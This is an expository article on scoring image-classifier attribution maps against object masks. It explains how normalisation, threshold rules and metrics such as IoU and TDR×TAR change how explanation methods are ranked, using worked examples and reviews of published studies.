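# Scoring explanations by thresholding attribution maps: how the choice of threshold biases comparisons between methods

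## How an attribution map becomes a detection score

An attribution map is an array with one score per pixel of an image. Each score estimates how much that pixel contributed to a model's prediction. Researchers compute these maps for image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image and return a score for each category on a list, such as "cat" or "balloon". People can view the map as a heat map over the image to see which parts contributed to the prediction. Developers use attribution maps to debug models, for instance to check whether a model has learned a spurious cue.

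*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a network $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a number between 0 and 1, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of any signal. For pictures, the baseline is usually a black image. The definition does not specify how to compute the contributions, and the many methods for doing so often give different maps for the same picture and model.

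Nobody knows the true contribution of a pixel, so researchers often check whether the high scores fall on the object that the model had to recognise, since they can look up where the object is. This check assumes that the model relies on the object and not on, say, the water around a duck.

Computing a detection score from an attribution map requires a ground-truth mask, a binary image that marks the object's pixels. People draw the masks for photographs, while masks for synthetic images are known from how the images were made. Turning the map into a score takes several steps, each involving a choice unrelated to the model. One of these choices, the threshold above which a pixel counts as detected, can determine which explanation method scores highest.

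### Four families of methods

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and his co-authors, is gradient-based: it moves from the baseline to the image along a straight line and adds up how sharply the output responds to each pixel on the way,

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Activation-based methods read the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that record where in the picture certain patterns occur. Class activation mapping (CAM), introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), adds up these grids with the weights that the network uses to score the class. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the weights from gradients instead, so it works on networks without the special final layers that CAM needs. LIME, a perturbation-based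 method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out random selections of patches, records the model's output for each altered picture, and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the patches' scores. XRAI, a region-based method (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), cuts the image into segments and ranks them by the Integrated Gradients scores inside them.

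The resulting maps differ in texture even before scoring. Integrated Gradients gives a grainy scatter of points. CAM and Grad-CAM start from a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that both papers used most, and enlarging it to the size of the picture produces smooth blobs. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. Integrated Gradients can also leave gaps because, with a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for a black pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the dark middle of a black beetle therefore receives no attribution, so they run the method with both a black and a white baseline. A mask covers the whole beetle, and comparing the map with it counts the gap as a miss whether or not the model used those pixels.

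### Negative values and normalisation

Integrated Gradients scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output between baseline and image, and some can be negative. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a picture with a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the output for "cat" from about 0 to 1.0, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the scores in the dog's region must sum to −0.4. A mask has no negative values, so whoever scores the map has to decide how to treat the negative scores.

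Researchers usually set negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues build this step into Grad-CAM because negative pixels probably belong to other categories, and they report that without it the maps sometimes highlight more than the target class and localise it less well. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) compare Grad-CAM with networks of their own design and also set negative gradients to zero, because that gave Grad-CAM its best results. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing only the patches with positive weight. XRAI sums the positive and negative values within each segment before ranking the segments, which removes scattered high scores in regions that sum to about zero. A researcher could also take absolute values, but a dog that counts as evidence against "cat" would then be marked as important for "cat", which is a false alarm.

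Next comes normalisation, which rescales the map to the range from 0 to 1. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found two versions in use in their field, which trains networks to locate objects from image-level labels alone. Writing $s_i$ for the raw score of pixel $i$, they are

$$\frac{s_i}{\max_k s_k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{s_i - \min_k s_k}{\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k}.$$

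The two give the same result whenever the lowest score in the image is zero, as it often is after negative values are removed. Both treat each image separately because the range of raw scores varies widely between images. Lobet and Chiaromonte instead divide every map by the largest value in the whole test set.

Dividing an attribution map by its own maximum always leaves at least one pixel at 1, so some pixel passes any threshold below 1, even if the map contains only faint noise. Dividing by the maximum across the data set instead preserves differences in strength between images. If an image's strongest pixel reaches only a fifth of that maximum, a threshold of 0.3 leaves its map empty and the object undetected.

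### The threshold and the box

A threshold $\tau$ turns the normalised map into a binary one by counting pixels that score at least $\tau$ as detected. Lowering $\tau$ can only add detected pixels, both on the object and off it. Because each image is normalised separately, $\tau$ is a fraction of that image's peak score, so the same $\tau$ corresponds to different raw scores in different images.

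Many data sets mark objects only with boxes, since outlines take more work to draw. For these data sets, Zhou and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues draw a box around the largest connected region in the thresholded map. Ignoring the smaller regions keeps stray pixels from lowering the score, but it also means that highlighting a second animal elsewhere in the picture doesn't raise it. Choe and colleagues first adopted this procedure, but later switched to drawing boxes around all the regions and finding the best match with the true boxes.

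### Comparing the map with the mask

In an example picture of 25 pixels, an object covers the 9 in the middle. The thresholded map marks the top two rows of the object and two corners of the background, but not the object's bottom row.

```
thresholded map      mask
0 0 0 0 0            0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 0            0 1 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 0            0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0            0 1 1 1 0
1 0 0 0 1            0 0 0 0 0
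```

Suppose this map came from thresholding a continuous map at 0.5. Before thresholding, the six pixels in the upper part of the object had a score of 0.8, the three in its lower row 0.3, the two corners 0.5 and the other 14 background pixels 0.1. Let $a_i$ be the value of the binary or continuous map at pixel $i$, and $m_i$ the value of the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The common measures are as follows.

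| Measure | Formula | Binary map | Continuous map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $\frac{\sum a_i m_i}{\sum a_i + \sum m_i - \sum a_i m_i}$ | 6/11 = 0.55 | 5.7/11.4 = 0.50 |
| Precision | $\frac{\sum a_i m_i}{\sum a_i}$ | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5.7/8.1 = 0.70 |
| Recall, or true detection rate (TDR) | $\frac{\sum a_i m_i}{\sum m_i}$ | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5.7/9 = 0.63 |
| True abstraction rate (TAR) | $\frac{\sum (1 - a_i)(1 - m_i)}{\sum (1 - m_i)}$ | 14/16 = 0.88 | 13.6/16 = 0.85 |
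| Detection score (one image) | TDR × TAR | 0.58 | 0.54 |

IoU is the number of pixels in both the detected region and the mask, divided by the number in either. Precision is the share of the detected region that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the region covers. The last three rows follow Lobet and Chiaromonte, who define TDR and TAR so that the same formulas work for binary and continuous maps. For a binary map, TDR is recall and TAR is specificity, the share of the background that the map leaves out. For a continuous map, TDR is the mean score inside the object and TAR is one minus the mean score outside it. Precision for a continuous map is the percentage of all attribution that falls inside the object, a test that Sundararajan and colleagues describe for hand-drawn boxes.

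TAR depends on how much background the picture contains, unlike IoU, precision and recall. If a wide empty margin enlarged the same picture to 100 pixels, with the same 8 pixels detected, TAR would rise from 0.88 to 0.98 (89 of 91 background pixels) and the other three measures would not change. A high TAR is therefore easy to reach when a small object sits in a large frame. Drawing a box around the largest connected region also changes the result. In the example, that region is the block of six pixels, and its box has an IoU of 6/9, or 0.67, with the true box. This is higher than the 0.55 for all the detected pixels because the box leaves out the two detected corner pixels.

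The detection score depends most of all on the threshold. For the same model, picture and continuous attribution map, a threshold of 0.3 keeps the whole object and only two background pixels, which gives a score of 0.88. A threshold of 0.6 loses the corners and the object's lower row, and the score is 0.67. Without any threshold, the score is 0.54.

### Averaging over images

A test set may hold thousands of pictures, and there is more than one way to combine them. The detection score of Lobet and Chiaromonte averages TDR over the $N$ test images, averages TAR over the same images, and multiplies the two averages:

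$$\text{Detection score} = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{TDR}_n \right) \times \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{TAR}_n \right).$$

The detection score is the product of the average TDR and the average TAR, which differs from the average of the per-image products. Suppose one image has a TDR of 1 and a TAR of 0.5, and another has the reverse. Both averages are 0.75, so the detection score is 0.56, although each image alone would score 0.5. A method that fails in opposite ways on different images can therefore score higher than it would on each image alone. Since neither factor can exceed 1, a detection score of 0.9 guarantees that both averages are at least 0.9. The product is also low for one-sided maps. A map that marks every pixel has a TDR of 1 and a TAR of 0, so it scores 0. A uniform grey map at 0.5 scores 0.25.

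When masks are available, Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images and compute a single precision and a single recall, so an image in which the object fills the frame affects recall more than one in which the object is small. When only boxes are available, they compute the share of images whose predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box. This score ignores how far above or below 0.5 each box falls.

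### Five ways to handle the threshold

Comparisons of explanation methods differ most visibly in how they set $\tau$, or whether they set it at all.

- No threshold, or naive detection. The researcher scores the normalised continuous map as it is, as in the right-hand column of the table above.
- A threshold fixed in advance. One number applies to every image and, as a rule, to every method. Zhou and colleagues cut CAM maps at 20% of the maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues cut Grad-CAM maps at 15%.
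- One threshold tuned for the data set, or optimal detection. The researcher tries many values and keeps the single one that gives the best score against the masks, separately for each method. Lobet and Chiaromonte tune theirs to the detection score; Choe and colleagues report the share of correct boxes at the best threshold.
- One threshold per image. The cut may depend on the map alone, as when Kapishnikov and colleagues display the highest-ranking 5% or 20% of the image area, whatever scores those pixels have. A researcher can also pick the best cut for each image with the help of its mask.
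- A threshold-free score. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues use in a modified form, a map earns a hit if its single highest pixel lies on the object. Choe and colleagues instead sweep the threshold over its whole range and compute the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Optimal detection uses an oracle threshold, which the researcher chooses using the masks of the test images. Any per-image threshold chosen using the image's mask is also an oracle threshold. Lobet and Chiaromonte tune on the test set and acknowledge that this requires masks, which users often lack. They also measure how wide a range of thresholds gives a good score, because a method with a wide range is easier to use without masks for tuning.

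## The thresholds that published comparisons have used

The earliest thresholds come from research on locating objects. To draw a box around an object, a researcher could train a classifier on category labels alone, compute an attribution map and threshold it. Studies that compare explanation methods later adopted this procedure, and sometimes the same threshold value.

### Fixed cut-offs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by how strongly the class score responds to it, ignoring the sign of the response. They built a colour model of the object from pixels above the 95% quantile of the image's scores (the top 5%), and one of the background from pixels below the 30% quantile. A segmentation algorithm called GraphCut then used these models to separate the object from the background, and the largest connected piece of foreground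 became the mask. They added the colour step because the map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so a plain threshold could miss the rest. They give no reason for the two percentages. Quantiles depend only on the order of the pixels' scores, so normalising the map doesn't change which pixels are selected. But the mask also depends on the picture's colours, so a good mask is weak evidence of a good map.

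This procedure had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 localisation challenge for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This means that for 46.4% of the test images, none of its five guesses, each a category with a box, was right.

Zhou and colleagues don't explain why they threshold CAM maps at 20% of the maximum. With this threshold, CAM had a top-5 error of 42.9% on the ImageNet test images. They then changed how they used the five guesses, drawing a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely categories and one loose box for the third. They kept this heuristic because it helped on the validation images, and the test error fell to 37.1%. This 5.8-point improvement is larger than plain CAM's 3.5-point lead over the 2013 entry, and part of that lead may come from the different network.

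Selvaraju and colleagues lowered the threshold to 15% for Grad-CAM, also without giving a reason. They report a top-1 error (one guess allowed) of 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM does better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. The CAM figures are those Zhou and colleagues had published for the same family of networks, so they are based on the 20% threshold. CAM also needs special final layers, which make its network classify slightly worse. The 0.69-point difference in top-1 error therefore reflects differences in the maps, the thresholds and the networks, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate their effects.

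Studies of weakly supervised localisation used the 20% threshold for years. In *MinMaxCAM*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) list CAM and five later studies, published between 2017 and 2020, that used a preset 0.2. They instead rescale each map by its minimum and maximum and try thresholds in 100 steps between 0 and 1, because Choe and colleagues had objected that the best threshold varies with the data and the network. They call the resulting score threshold-free, but it is a case of optimal detection because it is the score at the best threshold.

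### Tuning the cut-off for each method

The most informative early comparison is by Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, because it scores the same maps under three rules. Their own method, which they call Mask, searches for the smallest region whose blurring makes the class score collapse. They drew boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images from the maps of Mask and five other methods, and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the true box fell below 0.5. Each rule has one parameter, $\alpha$:

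- Value thresholding rescales the map to the range from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above $\alpha$.
- Energy thresholding keeps the most salient pixels that together hold a share $\alpha$ of the map's total.
- Mean thresholding keeps the pixels above $\alpha$ times the map's mean.

For each pairing of method and rule, they searched for the best $\alpha$ on a held-out set of images. This search still requires boxes, but it doesn't use the scored images, so the result is not an oracle threshold. The table gives the error rates in per cent, with the chosen $\alpha$ in brackets.

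| Method | Value | Energy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 44.0 (0.10) | 43.1 (0.95) | 43.2 (0.5) |
| Gradient | 46.0 (0.25) | 43.9 (0.10) | 41.7 (5.0) |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 (0.15) | 38.7 (0.60) | 39.0 (1.5) |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 (0.30) | 48.0 (0.70) | 47.5 (1.0) |
| Guided backprop | 50.2 (0.05) | 47.0 (0.30) | 42.0 (4.5) |
| Occlusion | 51.2 (0.30) | 49.4 (0.55) | 48.6 (1.0) |

The gradient row refers to the method of Simonyan and colleagues without the colour step. Guided backprop and excitation backprop send a modified signal backwards through the network. Occlusion covers parts of the picture and records how far the score drops.

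Mask comes first under value thresholding, second under energy thresholding and fourth under mean thresholding. Guided backprop rises from fifth to fourth to third, and its error falls by 8.2 points between the value rule and the mean rule. Grad-CAM's error changes by only 0.6 points across the three rules. The choice of rule therefore changes which method comes first and reorders the middle of the table, but occlusion comes last under all three. Fong and Vedaldi note that the rules affect the methods differently, and say they didn't expect Mask to do especially well at localisation because it searches for the smallest sufficient region, not the whole object.

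The best parameters also differed between methods, which matters for comparisons that apply the same cut-off to all of them. The best value threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, and the best multiple of the mean from 0.5 to 5. For Grad-CAM the best value threshold was 0.30, twice the 15% that Selvaraju and colleagues had used, although they worked with a different network from the one Fong and Vedaldi mainly used. Fong and Vedaldi don't report how much worse each method would have scored with a shared cut-off.

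The same comparison includes four more methods, with figures copied from earlier papers, each under a single threshold rule. CAM, for example, has an error of 48.1% with a threshold at the mean. Some of the six methods with figures for every rule have results that change a lot from one rule to another, so we can't tell how these four would compare under a different rule.

### Cut-offs computed from the map

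Thresholding attribution maps at their mean value became common with transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and uses a special token for classification. Its attention weights set how much each patch or the token draws on every other patch. Researchers use the token's weights directly as an attribution map or combine them with gradients and other signals.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, tested six ways of making attribution maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with object masks. They thresholded each map at its own mean and computed pixel accuracy, the share of pixels correctly labelled as object or background. They also computed average precision, which uses the ranking of the pixels and needs no threshold. Their own method scores highest on both measures, but the methods in second and third place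 swap. Partial LRP, which traces the output score back to the last attention layer, beats rollout, which multiplies the attention of successive layers, by 76.3% to 73.5% in pixel accuracy. Rollout is ahead in average precision, by 84.76% to 84.67%. The other three methods keep their order. The new method leads rollout by 6.2 points in pixel accuracy and by 1.3 points in average precision.

Chefer and colleagues give no reason for cutting at the mean. In the paper's test on film reviews, where the task was to find the words that support a verdict, they scored the top 10 to 80 word pieces, in steps of 10, to avoid "thresholding that may benefit some methods over others". They took no such precaution when measuring the pixel accuracy of their image maps.

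Otsu's method, published in 1979, looks for the cut that best separates the scores into two groups. For each possible threshold $\tau$, let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of pixels below it and at or above it, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the mean scores of the two groups. The method picks

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\; w_0 w_1 (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2 .$$

The quantity is the variance between the groups. It is large when the two means lie far apart and neither group is tiny.

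The same group used Otsu's method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), which explains the outputs of DETR, an object-detection transformer. They treated each explanation map as a segmentation of the detected object and scored the maps on 5,000 photographs. Partly because Otsu's method can leave holes in the masks, they lowered the IoU that a mask needs to count as correct from 0.5 to 0.2. They add in a footnote that under a stricter requirement the rival methods score barely above chance, and their own method scores only two to three times better than chance. The required IoU is a second threshold, and the researchers set it after seeing how the methods performed.

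Other studies fix the size of the detected region instead of its score. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), the detected region is always the top 60% of an attention map's entries. Transformers compute several attention maps in parallel, one per "head", and the score comes from whichever head best matches the true mask. So the threshold is fixed in advance, but the map is chosen using the true mask. Keeping 60% of the entries also limits the score. If an object fills a smaller share $p$ of the picture, the IoU can't exceed $p/0.6$, which is 0.33 for an object that fills a fifth of it.

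The 25-pixel map from the previous section, with object pixels at 0.8 and 0.3 and background pixels at 0.5 and 0.1, shows how much the results of these rules can differ.

| Rule | Cut-off | Object pixels kept (of 9) | Background pixels kept (of 16) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or 20% of the maximum | 0.12 or 0.16 | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.32 | 6 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Otsu | between 0.3 and 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.55 |
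| Smallest set holding half the total | 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Highest 60% of pixels | among those at 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |

Normalisation affects only some of these rules. Multiplying all scores by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, shifts the mean and Otsu's threshold in the same way as the scores, so the same pixels pass. But adding a constant can change which pixels pass under the energy rule, or under a threshold set at a multiple of the mean other than 1. In the example, subtracting the minimum of 0.1 from every pixel reduces the number of pixels needed to reach half the total from six to four, and the IoU under the energy rule falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

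### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent localisation tests use most of these rules side by side, and only some of them give a reason.

The cut at the mean is still a convention. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) calls the procedure of Chefer and colleagues a "standard protocol" and gives no other reason for using it. The paper compares four versions of one transformer: a baseline, two versions that each add a training objective (one for the inside of a random box in the picture, one for the outside), and a version with both. The version with both scores highest on every measure. On the ImageNet photographs, pixel accuracy after the cut at the mean and average precision rank the other three in opposite orders. Pixel accuracy is 80.94% for the outside objective, 80.69% for the baseline and 80.61% for the inside objective. Average precision is 84.69%, 85.39% and 86.03% for the same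 three. The accuracies are too close, within a third of a point, to read much into their order, but a reader who saw only average precision would conclude that the inside objective helps by itself and the outside objective hurts.

Fong and Vedaldi's tuning suggests that the mean may not suit every kind of map. They found that the best threshold was the mean itself for Grad-CAM and occlusion, but five times the mean for gradient maps. However, their task was drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, and none of the studies described here has repeated the search for transformer maps and pixel masks.

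*SegDebias* (2025) applies the energy rule to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The detected region is the smallest set of patches that holds 50% of the attention. The paper defends using a single threshold because it gives a concise measure of overlap, but that doesn't explain why the threshold should be 50%. Fong and Vedaldi's best shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

Schneider (2026) gives the fullest justification for a choice of threshold in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, which tests seven explanation methods for CLIP on nearly 2,000 artworks. She rejects fixed cut-offs such as 0.2 because they are sensitive to the method, the data set and even the category, and so lead to unstable conclusions. For each method she reports the share of correct boxes at the best threshold between 0.2 and 0.9. She calls this "threshold-independent",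 but she picks the best threshold on the test images, which makes it an oracle threshold. The range she chose also excludes the 15% threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used and the value thresholds that Fong and Vedaldi found best for three of their six methods.

Schneider also reports results for two levels of required overlap (IoU). On ArtDL, one of her data sets, Grad-CAM scores higher than its successor Grad-CAM++ (26.8% against 24.2%) when a box needs an IoU of 0.3, but lower (7.0% against 11.7%) when it needs 0.5. Tuning the threshold on the attribution map does not remove the need to choose this overlap threshold.

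Evaluations of explanations for object detectors can avoid a threshold altogether. In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) score localisation by the pointing game and by its energy-based version, the share of a map's total that falls inside the object's box. On both scores, G-CAME, a relative of Grad-CAM, comes first, D-CLOSE second and D-RISE third for every pairing of two detectors with two data sets. The gaps between the methods are much less stable than their order. For the detector YOLOX on the COCO photographs, D-CLOSE leads D-RISE by 1.3 points in the pointing game and by 17.0 points in the energy-based version.

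Some papers report scores both with and without a threshold. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which introduces an explanation method for CLIP, reports both versions of the pointing game alongside pixel accuracy, average precision and IoU. It acknowledges that a version of the method without one of its weighting factors scores higher on pixel accuracy and IoU, and attributes this to both measures favouring maps with more high-value pixels inside the mask. The description of the experimental set-up in *Visual Instance-aware Prompt Tuning* (2025) mentions "intensity thresholds" on normalised attention maps but gives no value, so nobody could repeat the test from that description.

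Thresholds vary in the same way across medical studies. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) describes 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as common choices in the literature. *RadPRISM* (2026) tunes its thresholds on a validation split and then applies them to the test split. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) sometimes replaces Otsu's two groups with three so that a small lesion doesn't merge with its surroundings. Outside attribution, *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) compares Otsu's method with two fixed brightness cut-offs and a clustering rule on masks drawn by image generators, and finds Otsu's the most robust of the four. Those masks are meant to be black and white, though, and most attribution maps don't divide so cleanly.

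### The rules side by side

In this table, "preset" means that the study names no data on which anyone tuned the threshold.

| Study | Normalisation | Threshold rule | Who chose the threshold, on what data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | None needed | 95% and 30% quantiles, then GraphCut | The researchers; preset |
| Zhou and colleagues | By the map's maximum | 20% of the maximum | The researchers; preset |
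| Selvaraju and colleagues | By the map's maximum | 15% of the maximum | The researchers; preset |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0 to 1 for the value rule | Value, energy or multiple of the mean | The researchers, for each method, on held-out images |
| Chefer and colleagues | None needed | Mean of the map, for pixel accuracy | Computed from each map |
| *Generic Attention-model Explainability* | None needed | Otsu | Computed from each map |
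| Wang and colleagues | By minimum and maximum | Best of 100 steps, for boxes | The researchers, by the best score against the true boxes |
| *Emergence of Segmentation* | None needed | Top 60% of entries | The researchers; preset, but with the best head chosen by the true mask |
| *SegDebias* | Share of total attention | Smallest set holding 50% | The researchers; preset |
| Nguyen and colleagues | None needed for the pointing game; share of the total for its energy version | None | Nobody |
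| *Visual Instance-aware Prompt Tuning* | Normalised, method not named | "Intensity thresholds" | Not stated in the set-up |
| Schneider | Not stated | Best value from 0.2 to 0.9 | The researcher, for each method, on the test images |
| *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* | None needed | Mean over the patches | Computed from each map, by a rule taken from Chefer and colleagues |
| *RadPRISM* | By minimum and maximum | Best value in steps of 0.01 | The researchers, on a validation split |

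## Why the ranking changes with the threshold

The ranking of two attribution maps can depend on the scoring rule, as a made-up example with ten pixels shows. The object covers four pixels and the background covers six. A pixel counts as detected if its score is at or above the threshold.

| | Object pixels | Background pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 (six times) |
| Map B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6 (once), 0.1 (five times) |

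In map A, every object pixel scores higher than every background pixel, so a threshold of 0.2 recovers the object exactly. No threshold can do this for map B, because a background pixel at 0.6 scores higher than an object pixel at 0.5. The detection scores (TDR × TAR) are as follows.

| Rule | Map A | Map B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.475 × 0.900 = 0.43 | 0.825 × 0.817 = 0.67 | B |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25 | 1.00 × 0.83 = 0.83 | B |
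| Threshold 0.2 | 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 × 0.83 = 0.83 | A |
| Best threshold | 1.00 | 0.83 | A |

Map A separates the object from the background perfectly, yet it loses under two of the four rules. A wins for thresholds above 0.1 and up to 0.3, B wins above 0.3 and up to 0.9, and the two tie everywhere else. A threshold picked at random between 0 and 1 is therefore three times as likely to put B ahead as to put A ahead. B's win is still meaningful, because a person looking at the two heat maps would see most of the object in B and a single bright dot in A. But the two rankings measure different things, and a paper that reports only one score usually covers only one of them.

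Choe and colleagues show the same kind of difference between maps of a duck photograph. CAM gives a sharp peak on the face, while two later methods, which hide parts of the picture or of the network's internal grids during training, spread the high scores over the body. The wider maps can give better boxes at a preset threshold, but the overlap with the true box differs much less when each map is given its best threshold. Choe and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed threshold can make a method look better even when its maps haven't improved.

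### Why the naive rule favours high contrast

The naive rule seems to avoid thresholds, but it is equivalent to using all of them. A pixel with the value $a$ passes every threshold from 0 up to $a$, so the share of thresholds that it passes is $a$ itself:

$$a = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[a \ge \tau]\, d\tau .$$

Taking the mean of both sides over the object pixels, and doing the same for $1 - a$ over the background pixels, gives

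$$\text{TDR}_{\text{naive}} = \int_0^1 \text{TDR}(\tau)\, d\tau , \qquad \text{TAR}_{\text{naive}} = \int_0^1 \text{TAR}(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

The continuous TDR is the thresholded TDR averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Map A's thresholded TDR is 1 for thresholds up to 0.3 and 0.25 above that, so its continuous TDR is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, as in the table. Thresholds above 0.3 make up 70% of the range and miss three of A's four object pixels. A researcher who could see the masks would never use those thresholds, but the average gives every threshold equal weight.

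A map needs values near 0 and 1 to score well under the naive rule. Suppose all object pixels have the value $h$ and all background pixels a lower value $l$. Any threshold between $l$ and $h$ recovers the object exactly, but the naive score is $h(1 - l)$, which is only 0.36 when $h = 0.6$ and $l = 0.4$.

If all pixels but one stay fixed, the naive score is a linear function of the remaining pixel's value. Either 0 or 1 therefore scores at least as well, on average, as any value in between, even when the intermediate value expresses real uncertainty. For example, if a pixel has a 60% chance of lying on the object, giving it a value of 0.6 scores no higher on average than the better of 0 and 1.

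A change of contrast can therefore also reverse a naive ranking. Suppose a researcher caps all values in both maps at 0.3 and then divides by 0.3. The object pixels in both maps are now 1 and most background pixels are 0.33, but B's stray background pixel has also risen to 1. The naive scores become 0.67 for A and 0.56 for B, so A now ranks higher. Capping adds no information about the object, and people often cap heat maps just to make them easier to read.

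This matters when one method's design pushes its values toward the extremes. PiNets, the networks that Lobet and Chiaromonte compare with Grad-CAM, compute an attribution map first and build the prediction from it. In their test on images of shapes, the last step in computing a PiNet's map is a sigmoid, which turns large positive numbers into values near 1 and large negative numbers into values near 0. Grad-CAM has no such step, so the sigmoid could give PiNets an advantage under the naive rule even if both methods ranked the pixels equally well.

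The score at the best threshold can be lower than the naive score. For example, a constant map of 0.5 scores 0.25 without a threshold but 0 at every threshold. A threshold of 0.5 or less marks the whole picture, which makes TAR 0, and a higher one marks nothing, which makes TDR 0.

The reason is that the naive score multiplies two averages, which isn't the same as averaging the products. As the threshold rises, TDR can only fall and TAR can only rise. For two quantities that move in opposite directions, the product of the averages is at least as large as the average of the products:

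$$\text{TDR}_{\text{naive}} \times \text{TAR}_{\text{naive}} \;\ge\; \int_0^1 \text{TDR}(\tau)\,\text{TAR}(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

For map A the two sides are 0.43 and 0.38, and for map B they are 0.67 and 0.65. The difference between the sides is minus the covariance of two quantities that lie between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 0.25. The average on the right can't exceed the score at the best threshold, so the naive score can exceed the optimal score by at most 0.25. The constant map reaches this limit. A paper that reports a higher naive score than optimal score for a weak method isn't necessarily wrong.

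### How one extreme pixel changes the other values

Map A has low values on most of the object because normalisation divides every pixel's raw score by that of the strongest pixel. In the table below, the raw score of A's strongest pixel varies, while the other object pixels stay at 0.3 and the background pixels at 0.1.

| Raw score of the strongest pixel | Other object pixels after division | Background after division | Naive | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 | Best threshold |
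|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Nine of the ten pixels keep the same raw score in every row, and the tenth always lies on the object. Yet the score at a threshold of 0.2 goes from 0 to 1 and then down to 0.25. Only the best threshold, which changes with the values, gives the same score each time. Grainy maps are more prone to this problem than smooth ones, because a single pixel in a smooth map can't have a much higher value than its neighbours.

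The best threshold gives this protection for one image. In a test set, a single threshold has to suit every image, so it matters whether the researcher divides each map by its own maximum or by the maximum of the whole data set. Two cases, each with two images, show that either choice can fail.

In the first case, the two maps have the same pattern at different strengths. In one image, the object has a raw score of 1.0 and the background 0.3. In the other, the object has 0.25 and the background 0.075. Dividing each map by its own maximum makes them identical, so one threshold recovers both objects and the detection score is 1.00. Dividing both by the data-set maximum, which is 1.0, leaves the values unchanged. The threshold must then be above 0.3 to exclude the first background and no higher than 0.25 to keep the second object. No threshold can do both, so the best possible detection score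 is 0.50.

In the second case, one image has map A, and the other has a map with 0.3 on the whole object and 0.1 on the background. A raw score of 0.3 indicates the object in both. If both maps are divided by the data-set maximum, a threshold of 0.2 recovers both objects and the score is 1.00. If each map is instead divided by its own maximum, the second map's background rises to 0.33, above most of the object in map A, and the best score falls to 0.63.

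Image-wise division thus suits methods whose maps vary in overall strength from image to image, while data-set-wise division suits methods whose raw scores are comparable across images. Lobet and Chiaromonte report that dividing by the test-set maximum worked better than dividing by each image's or each batch's maximum. Their images were all made the same way, which may be why raw scores were comparable, but they don't say whether every method benefited equally.

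Data-set-wise division also has a weakness, because adding a single image to the test set can change the naive TDR of all the others. If the added image has a pixel ten times as strong as the strongest pixel in any other image, no value in the other maps exceeds 0.1 after division, so the naive TDR of each of those images is at most 0.1.

### Where the best threshold lies

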